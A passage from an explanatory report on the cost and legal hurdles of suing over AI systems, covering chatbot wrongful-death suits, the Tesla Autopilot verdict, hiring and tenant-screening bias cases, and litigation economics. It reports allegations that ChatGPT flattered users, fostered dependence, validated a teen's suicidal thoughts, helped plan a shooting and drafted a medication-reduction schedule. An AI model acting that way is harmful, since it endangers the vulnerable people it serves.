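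Judges can limit the cost of disclosure by narrowing a request for "all documents", ordering a sample first, or making the person asking pay part of the bill. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a job discrimination case from the early 2000s, the judge ordered the bank to restore a sample of old emails before deciding whether to require the rest, and then made the plaintiff pay part of the cost. Splitting the cost may be fair between two companies, but a rejected payroll clerk might not be able to afford even a small share.

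When evidence contains trade secrets, courts usually issue a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. The strictest orders let only the other side's lawyers and approved experts see it. Mahon Scoles found that in the vast majority of disputes over secret algorithms, courts ordered disclosure on terms like these. If everyone obeys the order, it largely resolves the worry that competitors will learn the secrets.

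Access can still come on terms so strict that it is nearly worthless. Before the court ruled in *Pickett*, Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert read TrueAllele's code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with no electronic devices and only handwritten notes. The expert would have had to accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach and carry $3 million of insurance. The court found that nobody could review the code meaningfully on those terms.

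A protective order also stops one claimant from sharing what they learn with the next. Pickett's lawyers could point to the problem in FST because experts had made it public. Another applicant who sued over the same program as Denby would have to justify access from the beginning, even if Denby's expert had found that the program gives lower scores to people with long careers, if that case had settled with the report still sealed.

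## Why have injury claims against AI products gone further?

When a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, his parents can often read those conversations on his phone or laptop. Carol Denby would need a court order and a statistician to learn as much about her hiring score. The parents also already know that an injury occurred, and they don't have to compare their son with thousands of other users, because their claim is about what happened to him.

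The sums are also much larger, so a lawyer can build a whole case around one badly injured client. iTutorGroup paid less than $1,825 for each applicant it allegedly rejected because of age. In 2025 a Miami jury decided that Tesla owed $23.1 million in compensation to one man badly injured by a car using its Autopilot software.

These advantages help explain why suits against chatbot makers multiplied in 2026, but by early December no jury had decided an injury claim against one. Several families have settled, and some claims have survived a motion to dismiss, as Derek Mobley's suit against Workday did in 2024. The verdict against Tesla is the main example of an injury claim over an AI product succeeding at trial.

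### Is a chatbot a product?

In a product liability case, the claimant has to show that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. It is harder to show that a chatbot is a product than that a ladder is, because most of what reaches a chatbot's user is text.

American courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that they couldn't sue the publisher under product liability law. The court said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart, because it produces sentences but its maker also decides what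 it remembers, how readily it agrees with people and when it ends a conversation.

Claimants therefore concentrate on these design choices. In a petition filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they objected to ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

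OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Most also claim negligence, so their cases could continue. In the social media lawsuits, the judge overseeing California's state cases ruled in 2023 that the apps were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. The judge overseeing the federal cases considered each feature separately and treated some, such as parental controls, as products.

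### Free speech and Section 230

Chatbot makers also argue that the First Amendment protects what their systems write. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, partly because the First Amendment protected the song. Claimants answer that a song carries a person's message to everyone who hears it, while a chatbot generates a private reply that nobody at the company wrote or approved. The companies' best response is that users have a right to receive information and ideas, whatever produces them.

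Section 230 fits chatbots less well as a defence, because it protects websites from claims over information from "another information content provider", and a chatbot composes its own replies. A company could still argue that those replies depend on the user's prompts and on text that other people wrote. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. But the best-known ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, doesn't settle the question, because the company didn't raise Section 230.

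Under a California statute, a company also can't avoid liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, according to White & Case. It can still dispute that the AI caused the harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. It was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a chatbot.

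In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) describes this as rejecting the argument that such output is categorically protected. Character.AI could have raised the argument again later.

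The case ended before that could happen. Since January 2026 Character.AI and Google have settled several suits, including Garcia's, over harm to users, without disclosing what they paid her. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges may follow or ignore. Another family can't tell from the settlement whether the companies expected to lose or wanted to avoid a public trial.

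### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the Raines' claim that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they can prove this, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that a safer design was impractical. The Raines later added allegations of intentional misconduct, which could support punitive damages.

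OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing, it said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

In February 2026 a California judge ordered that the Raines' case and 11 others be coordinated under one judge, and paused them until that judge was assigned. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. At a hearing in July, claimants' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon reach 50 or more. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, and none had gone to trial. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years.

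Coordinating the cases saves claimants money because they can share the cost of questioning OpenAI's witnesses and reading its documents. But it also makes the first family to sue OpenAI over a death wait for a timetable that suits dozens of others. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would affect all the coordinated cases at once.

Another court might rule sooner. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

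OpenAI's win in a defamation case offers little guidance on physical injuries. A man named Walters sued after ChatGPT produced false accusations about him, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial. Ryan and colleagues think the decision is narrow because the person who received the accusations knew they were false and never repeated them. The court also relied on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Such warnings may stop a reader from believing a false accusation, but they wouldn't necessarily protect someone who is already suicidal.

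### What claimants learned from the social media cases

Many of the lawyers suing chatbot makers had already sued social media companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021, helped bring Garcia's case and many of the cases against OpenAI. In the social media suits, lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling and frequent notifications rather than anything users had posted. This helped them avoid some objections based on Section 230 and free speech.

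The approach produced results in March 2026, when a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that this settlement may have encouraged the attorneys general to pursue other technology companies.

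Florida had already sued OpenAI on June 1. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product and contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and he wants to hold Altman personally liable. In September he requested an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

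On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, which was another of the claims against Meta. Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

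A state usually doesn't need to prove that a misleading claim about safety caused a particular person's death, so it can avoid the hardest part of a family's case. It can also seek penalties based on the number of violations. But the penalties generally go to the state, and a finding that OpenAI misled consumers wouldn't establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

The social media cases also suggest limits. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts were suing over children's mental health but were not themselves the people injured.

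### Must a chatbot company warn the police?

Some of the 2026 suits come from people who never used the chatbot. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn of the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the motion). The widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

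OpenAI knew more about the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff had discussed calling the police but decided not to. In April, victims and their families filed seven suits, claiming both that OpenAI should have reported her and that ChatGPT was defective (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, plaintiffs in further suits alleged that public relations executives had overruled the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026).

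People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Psychotherapists are an exception in California and many other states. If a patient threatens an identifiable person, the therapist may have to warn that person or take other precautions. OpenAI argues that this duty doesn't extend to the developer of a chatbot. A therapist knows the patient and has training in judging threats, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users could end up reporting many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. That worry is weaker when employees have already reviewed an account and considered it dangerous. The families would still have to show that a report would probably have led the police to prevent the attack.

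These victims also didn't have the chat logs at first, since the logs belonged to the attacker. Courts can quickly order a company to hand them over. In April a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that about a week later a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his logs. One person's chat logs are much easier to hand over than the hiring records Denby needs, but they don't show what the company knew from its own safety tests.

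### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

A death soon after a long conversation with ChatGPT doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it. In August 2025 OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical and it had no effect on them, about 63,000 of them would still die by suicide each year. Distressed people may also use chatbots more, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users wouldn't prove harm either.

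California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct needn't be the only cause, but it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A jury in a suicide case would therefore have to decide whether the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently.

A chat log can help prove causation because it shows who introduced an idea and how the conversation changed. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his father, says that the chatbot started these conversations unprompted, that Mathias had no history of mental illness, and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the log supports this account, his father has a stronger case on this point than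 the family of someone who was suicidal before using a chatbot.

The log can also help the company. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting the conversations selectively. Those refusals make it harder to argue that ChatGPT had no working safeguards, but one useful answer about weapons could matter more than hundreds of them.

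Courts once tended to treat suicide as the victim's independent act, which broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. Many now make exceptions, for example if the defendant caused an uncontrollable impulse or had a special duty to prevent the suicide. Families can argue that the danger was foreseeable because the user described it to the chatbot in writing. In cases about crimes, another person chose to cause the harm, so the claimant has to show that the attacker would have done less harm without the chatbot's help.

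Claims over medical advice may be easier to prove. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to reduce her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If she followed the schedule and then had a fatal seizure, a doctor could explain how reducing the medication led to the seizure. The parties could still argue about whether she should have relied on a chatbot.

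### Benavides v. Tesla

The Tesla case shows that a user's mistake doesn't always defeat a claim. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

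Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that the car had failed to warn him and that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on a road the system wasn't designed for. Tesla said McGee was fully to blame, because it had told drivers in its manual to stay in control. Unlike OpenAI, Tesla couldn't argue that it had supplied a service.

The claimants' most important evidence was a "collision snapshot", a record of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla later told the claimants that it didn't have the snapshot.

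In 2024 the claimants' lawyers recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer, but he objected that this could overwrite the evidence. The two sides then agreed on terms for him to access the data. He worked from a copy and within minutes found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the snapshot on its own servers.

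The data showed the car had detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The claimants said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said the same data proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla's initial failure to produce the snapshot was intentional, but made the company pay for recovering the data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data after a similar crash today.

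Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement offer from Tesla. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It put the claimants' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

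Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber, a business lobby, argued that the law shouldn't require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Uthmeier also supported Tesla, five weeks after suing OpenAI. He argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total award to about $170 million.

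## Who can afford to sue?

Dillon Angulo's lawyers could afford to hire a hacker and fight Tesla for years because a jury might award him millions of dollars. Carol Denby, the payroll clerk, has lost some months of wages. Few people in her position can pay a lawyer by the hour, so most need one who will work for a contingency fee. The lawyer takes a share of whatever the client recovers, often a third, and gets nothing if the client loses. The lawyer usually also pays for experts and other expenses during the case.

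A lawyer who wants to stay in business should take such a case only if

fee share × chance of winning × damages > cost of the case.

Suppose Denby lost $40,000 in pay before she found another job, and a lawyer estimates that she has a 30 percent chance of winning. If the lawyer takes a third of any award, the expected fee is 1/3 × 0.3 × $40,000, or $4,000. A statistician charging $400 an hour would use up that whole fee in ten hours.

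Now suppose 15,000 older applicants sue together. A fair program would have rejected most of them too, so their average loss is only $2,000. Even so, the expected fee is $3 million, and one expert analysis can cover all their claims.

| Claim (invented figures) | Damages | Lawyer's expected fee |
|---|---|---|
| Denby alone | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| One of the 15,000 applicants, alone | $2,000 | $200 |
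| All 15,000 together | $30 million | $3 million |
| One death or severe injury | $10 million | $1 million |

The case therefore often depends on whether a judge lets the applicants sue as a group, and the lawyer has to spend a lot of money before the judge decides. If the chance of approval is only 50%, and the individual claims are worthless without it, the $3 million falls to an expected $1.5 million.

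Discrimination law limits damages in ways that make many lawsuits harder to justify financially. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can recover punitive damages or damages for distress only for intentional discrimination, so a disparate impact claim mostly yields lost pay. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows neither kind of damages, although it doubles lost pay for wilful violations.

A winning plaintiff can make the defendant pay her lawyer, but a lawyer who relies on that payment risks working for nothing. A lawyer who spends 200 hours on Denby's case at $400 an hour could ask for $80,000 after a win. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the lawyer would earn an average of $24,000 for $80,000 of work. In 1992 the Supreme Court barred judges from increasing such awards to make up for the risk of losing. Title VII also lets winners recover experts' fees, but the age statute doesn't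 mention them, so Denby might have to pay her statistician even if she won.

Real costs can be far higher than these. In a class action over electronic pest repellers at the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2020), the plaintiffs' lawyers reported $700,228 in expenses and 4,475 hours of work, worth $2.65 million at the rates they used. The total, about $3.35 million, is more than the expected fee from all 15,000 applicants.

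### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, received an email saying that a "third-party service" had rejected her rental application, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The service used a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. Louis had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much or all of a tenant's rent. She and another applicant sued in 2022, alleging that the score relied heavily on debts unrelated to renting and so disadvantaged voucher holders, especially those who were Black or Hispanic.

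SafeRent agreed to settle for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and $1,175,000 of that went into a fund for the applicants. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024) gives SafeRent's estimate that 3,300 to 4,200 people qualified. If all had claimed, the average payment would have been roughly $240 to $320 after administrative costs and awards to the two named plaintiffs. No contingency-fee lawyer would have taken a single claim that small.

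The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (2024) awarded the lawyers $1,077,548 in fees and $22,452 for expenses. The expenses were low because the case settled before formal discovery, but the lawyers had researched it for nearly a year before filing. They had agreed to work for nothing if they lost, and the $1.1 million they received for succeeding was less than the value of their time and expenses. A firm that depended on such cases would struggle to survive. Two of the three organisations representing the applicants were non-profits, Greater Boston Legal Services and the National Consumer Law Center.

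Besides making the payments, SafeRent must for five years stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score for them. However, the judge approved the classes only for the settlement. Her *Final Approval Order* (2024) also states that the settlement is no evidence that the case could have gone to trial as a class action, so the next group of tenants would have to win that argument themselves.

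### What can break up a group

Many people have given up the right to sue as a group before anything goes wrong. An arbitration clause keeps disputes out of court, and a class waiver requires each person to bring a claim alone. Companies often put both in the terms that customers or employees accept. In 2011 the Supreme Court enforced a class waiver against customers of the phone company AT&T, in a dispute over about $30 in sales tax. In 2018 it enforced class waivers against employees too. That year the labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated that arbitration clauses covered about 60 million American workers, more than half of non-union private-sector employees.

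In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled against shops and restaurants that wanted to sue American Express together under competition law. The merchants had shown that the expert analysis would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and might exceed $1 million, while the largest individual claim was worth $38,549, even after the tripling that competition law allows. The Court still enforced the class waiver, which barred them from combining their claims. It reasoned that they kept the right to pursue their claims, even if doing so would cost more than they could win.

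Job applicants are less likely than employees to be bound by an arbitration clause because they haven't yet signed an employment contract, but some employers put a clause in the application form. Chatbot users usually accept terms of service, which can include one too. At a US Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother said that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration and argued that a contract her son accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100.

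Defenders of arbitration point out that it is quicker than court and that the employer usually pays the arbitrator, so it may well suit a worker with a simple dispute over unpaid overtime. It suits Denby much less, because she needs thousands of other people's results to prove her claim. Lawyers have sometimes used arbitration clauses against companies by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 couriers' claims, which meant paying about $9.5 million in fees. Companies have since rewritten their terms to make this harder, for example by requiring arbitrators to handle similar claims in batches.

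Even without a waiver, a judge can break up a group whose members' claims differ too much, as Workday has asked the judge to do in Derek Mobley's case. Under the hypothetical figures above, a $2,000 claim brought separately would be worth $200 to a lawyer.

### When a statute fixes the damages

If money keeps people from suing, lawsuits should be more common where the law makes small claims valuable. Illinois is a good test case. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they can do so without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Lawyers have filed well over a thousand class actions under the act, and Facebook paid $650 million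 to settle one over software that recognised faces in users' photos.

Fixed damages help by giving a value to an injury that cost the victim no money and by making everyone's claim alike, so a judge has less reason to break up the group. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but allowed only its attorney general to sue. The state brought its first case in 2022, over the same Facebook feature, and settled for $1.4 billion two years later. People in both states could see Facebook suggesting names for faces in their photos, so the difference in the number of suits can't be due to how easily they could detect the feature.

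Even with money available, few lawyers used the Illinois act until 2015. Once they did, the potential awards were very large, because an employee might scan a finger several times a day and each scan could count separately. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

Copyright law works in a similar way. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. Copyright owners can claim $750 to $150,000 per work without proving that they lost sales. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringement was innocent. The class covered 482,460 works, so damages would have been about $362 million at $750 per work and about $72 billion at $150,000. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs and fees.

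The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), in the Anthropic case, shows why lawyers find such cases attractive. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent $2.6 million on experts, discovery and other expenses. Their time, including work still to come, was worth $27.1 million, and the judge awarded them 3.75 times that amount, or $101.6 million. With that multiplier, a firm could lose nearly three-quarters of its cases and still cover the value of its time. With the multiplier in the SafeRent case, a firm would fall short even if it won every case. Several people have appealed against the Anthropic settlement, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

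Comparing registered and unregistered books in the case helps separate the effect of money from other causes. The class included only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which is also generally a condition for claiming fixed damages. Anthropic copied unregistered books from the same libraries, and the owners of those books could discover this just as easily, but they got nothing from the settlement. When some of them objected, the judge said the settlement didn't cover their works, so they remain free to sue. But they would generally have to prove their actual losses instead of claiming fixed damages.

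Copyright owners have other advantages too. The New York Times can pay its own lawyers, and authors can check whether their book is on a list of pirated books. So the large number of copyright suits doesn't prove that money is the main obstacle to discrimination claims. The Illinois suits are better evidence, because most of the people suing are ordinary workers and consumers. In their case against Eightfold, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are partly trying to bring fixed damages into hiring by treating applicants' scores as consumer reports.

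### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is accounting software that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. From 1999 it reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted hundreds of them. Horizon isn't AI, but the people it harmed faced the same problem of proving that a company's software was wrong.

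In 2007 Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, represented himself in the High Court when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost, the judge ordered him to pay about £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs, and he went bankrupt.

A decade later Castleton was one of 555 people suing the Post Office as a group, led by another former sub-postmaster, Alan Bates. This time a litigation funder, a company that pays for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds, covered the cost. The group could afford experts who examined Fujitsu's own records of known errors. The two sides signed the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Confidential Settlement Deed* (2019) on 10 December 2019, and six days later the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Journalists and forensic accountants had also found problems with the software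 since 2007, but Castleton could not have paid for the expert work that proved them in court.

The Post Office paid £57.75 million, but the claimants kept only £11 million after legal costs, according to the Law Gazette. That is about £20,000 each, far less than many had lost. The government later made an interim payment of £19.5 million to the same 555 people, more than they had kept from the lawsuit.

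### Presuming that the computer was right

Sub-postmasters also had to contend with a rule of English evidence under which criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, prosecutors had to show that a computer was reliable before using its records. Parliament abolished that requirement partly because it was a burden in routine cases, such as those involving breath-testing machines.

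A defendant can rebut the presumption, but first needs evidence of a fault, which may be in logs that the software's owner holds. The person least able to pay therefore bears the initial cost of getting that evidence. It is unclear whether the rule also applies in civil cases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that it was never introduced for them, while members of the House of Lords have described it as applying to both civil and criminal cases.

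The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in January 2025 (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A year later, peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would let criminal courts admit computer evidence only if it met certain conditions (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). One supporter complained about the delay since the consultation (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). But in March 2026 the legal presumption on computer evidence was still in place, and peers were discussing changes to court procedure rules instead.

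Abolishing it would help people accused because of faulty records more than it would help Denby. A hiring program can work exactly as its developer intended and still put older applicants at a disadvantage, so she would have to prove the disadvantage either way.

### Agencies, non-profits and funders

A public agency doesn't need a share of the damages, and an employee's arbitration agreement doesn't bind it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could sue iTutorGroup even though the case settled for only $365,000. But the agency received 88,531 charges in the 2024 fiscal year and filed 111 lawsuits, about one for every 800 charges. It has also retreated from disparate impact claims, which private lawyers find least profitable. State attorneys general can bring some of the suits that others don't, as they have against OpenAI, but they choose their cases with voters in mind.

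Non-profits can take a case for the change it might bring. The new restrictions on SafeRent may be worth more to voucher holders than the $1.2 million fund, but they didn't earn the lawyers anything extra. Funding limits non-profits too. Legal aid groups that accept grants from the Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States, are not allowed to bring class actions.

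Litigation funders apply much the same test as contingency-fee lawyers. English funders often look for damages of about ten times the case's budget. At that ratio, the 15,000 applicants with $30 million at stake could get at most $3 million in funding, and Denby alone could get at most $4,000. Funding therefore helps groups that have a large claim but lack cash. In England it has also become legally riskier, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that many funding agreements were unenforceable. The government has promised legislation to reverse the ruling's effect.

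### Suing without a lawyer

AI could make it cheaper to sue. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of new cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490, and almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. There were another 29,323 such cases by May 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

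Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed from 2019 to 2022, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so it doesn't show how many people without lawyers used AI. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, since everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time and there is no comparison group. But the timing is consistent with that explanation. So is the fact that the increase was concentrated in areas where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and was nearly absent in areas such as patents.

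It is less clear whether AI is replacing lawyers or helping people sue who otherwise would not have. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years, cases without a lawyer on at least one side rose by 62 percent, while fully represented cases fell by 3 percent. The drop in represented cases could account for only a fraction of the increase in cases without a lawyer on at least one side. *The New Pro Se* (2026) also found no clear evidence that AI had displaced lawyers.

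Most of these people still lose. Among recent cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 63 percent, and people without lawyers clearly won fewer than 1 percent. Both figures are close to what they were before chatbots. About 23 percent settled, up from 20 percent. Because there are so many more cases, the number of quick settlements more than doubled, from about 390 to over 900 per quarter, so some people are probably getting money they once wouldn't have. But MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* mentions data suggesting that judges dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often than others.

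Shah and Levy classify employment discrimination as a simple type of case, because people represented themselves in 18 percent of these suits even before chatbots. A suit over a biased score is harder to bring without a lawyer. Denby could draft a complaint with a chatbot and pay the $405 filing fee, but she would still need the vendor's data and an expert whose analysis a court would accept. Courts generally don't let people without lawyers represent a class, so she could sue only for her own claim, worth $40,000 at most. She also might not be allowed to read the evidence. SafeRent explained how its scores worked on the condition that only the other side's lawyers could see the explanation.

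## Does liability make companies safer when few victims sue?

A company that wants to keep its costs down will compare the price of a precaution with the amount it would save in payments to victims. Those payments depend on the enforcement rate, the share of harms for which the party that caused them ends up paying. If courts set damages equal to the victim's loss, then

expected liability = harm × enforcement rate.

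Suppose a chatbot injures 20 people a year, each injury does $1 million of harm, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would prevent half of the injuries. The precaution would prevent $10 million of harm a year, twice its cost. If every victim recovered in full, the company would save that $10 million in damages, so it would take the precaution. At an enforcement rate of 2 percent, it would expect to pay only $400,000 a year without the precaution and $200,000 with it. It would not spend $5 million to save $200,000. The company would take the precaution only if the enforcement rate rose above 50 percent.

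A 2 percent rate is realistic for some injuries. In the New York hospital study, about 1.5 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim, and not every claim succeeds.

Even then, a company still has a reason to take very cheap precautions, as these invented figures show.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Enforcement rate above which the company acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a crisis hotline number | $50,000 | $4 million | 1.25% |
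| Checking users' ages | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |
| Retraining the model | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |

At 2 percent, the company shows the hotline number but does nothing more, because it takes only precautions that prevent at least $50 of harm per dollar spent.

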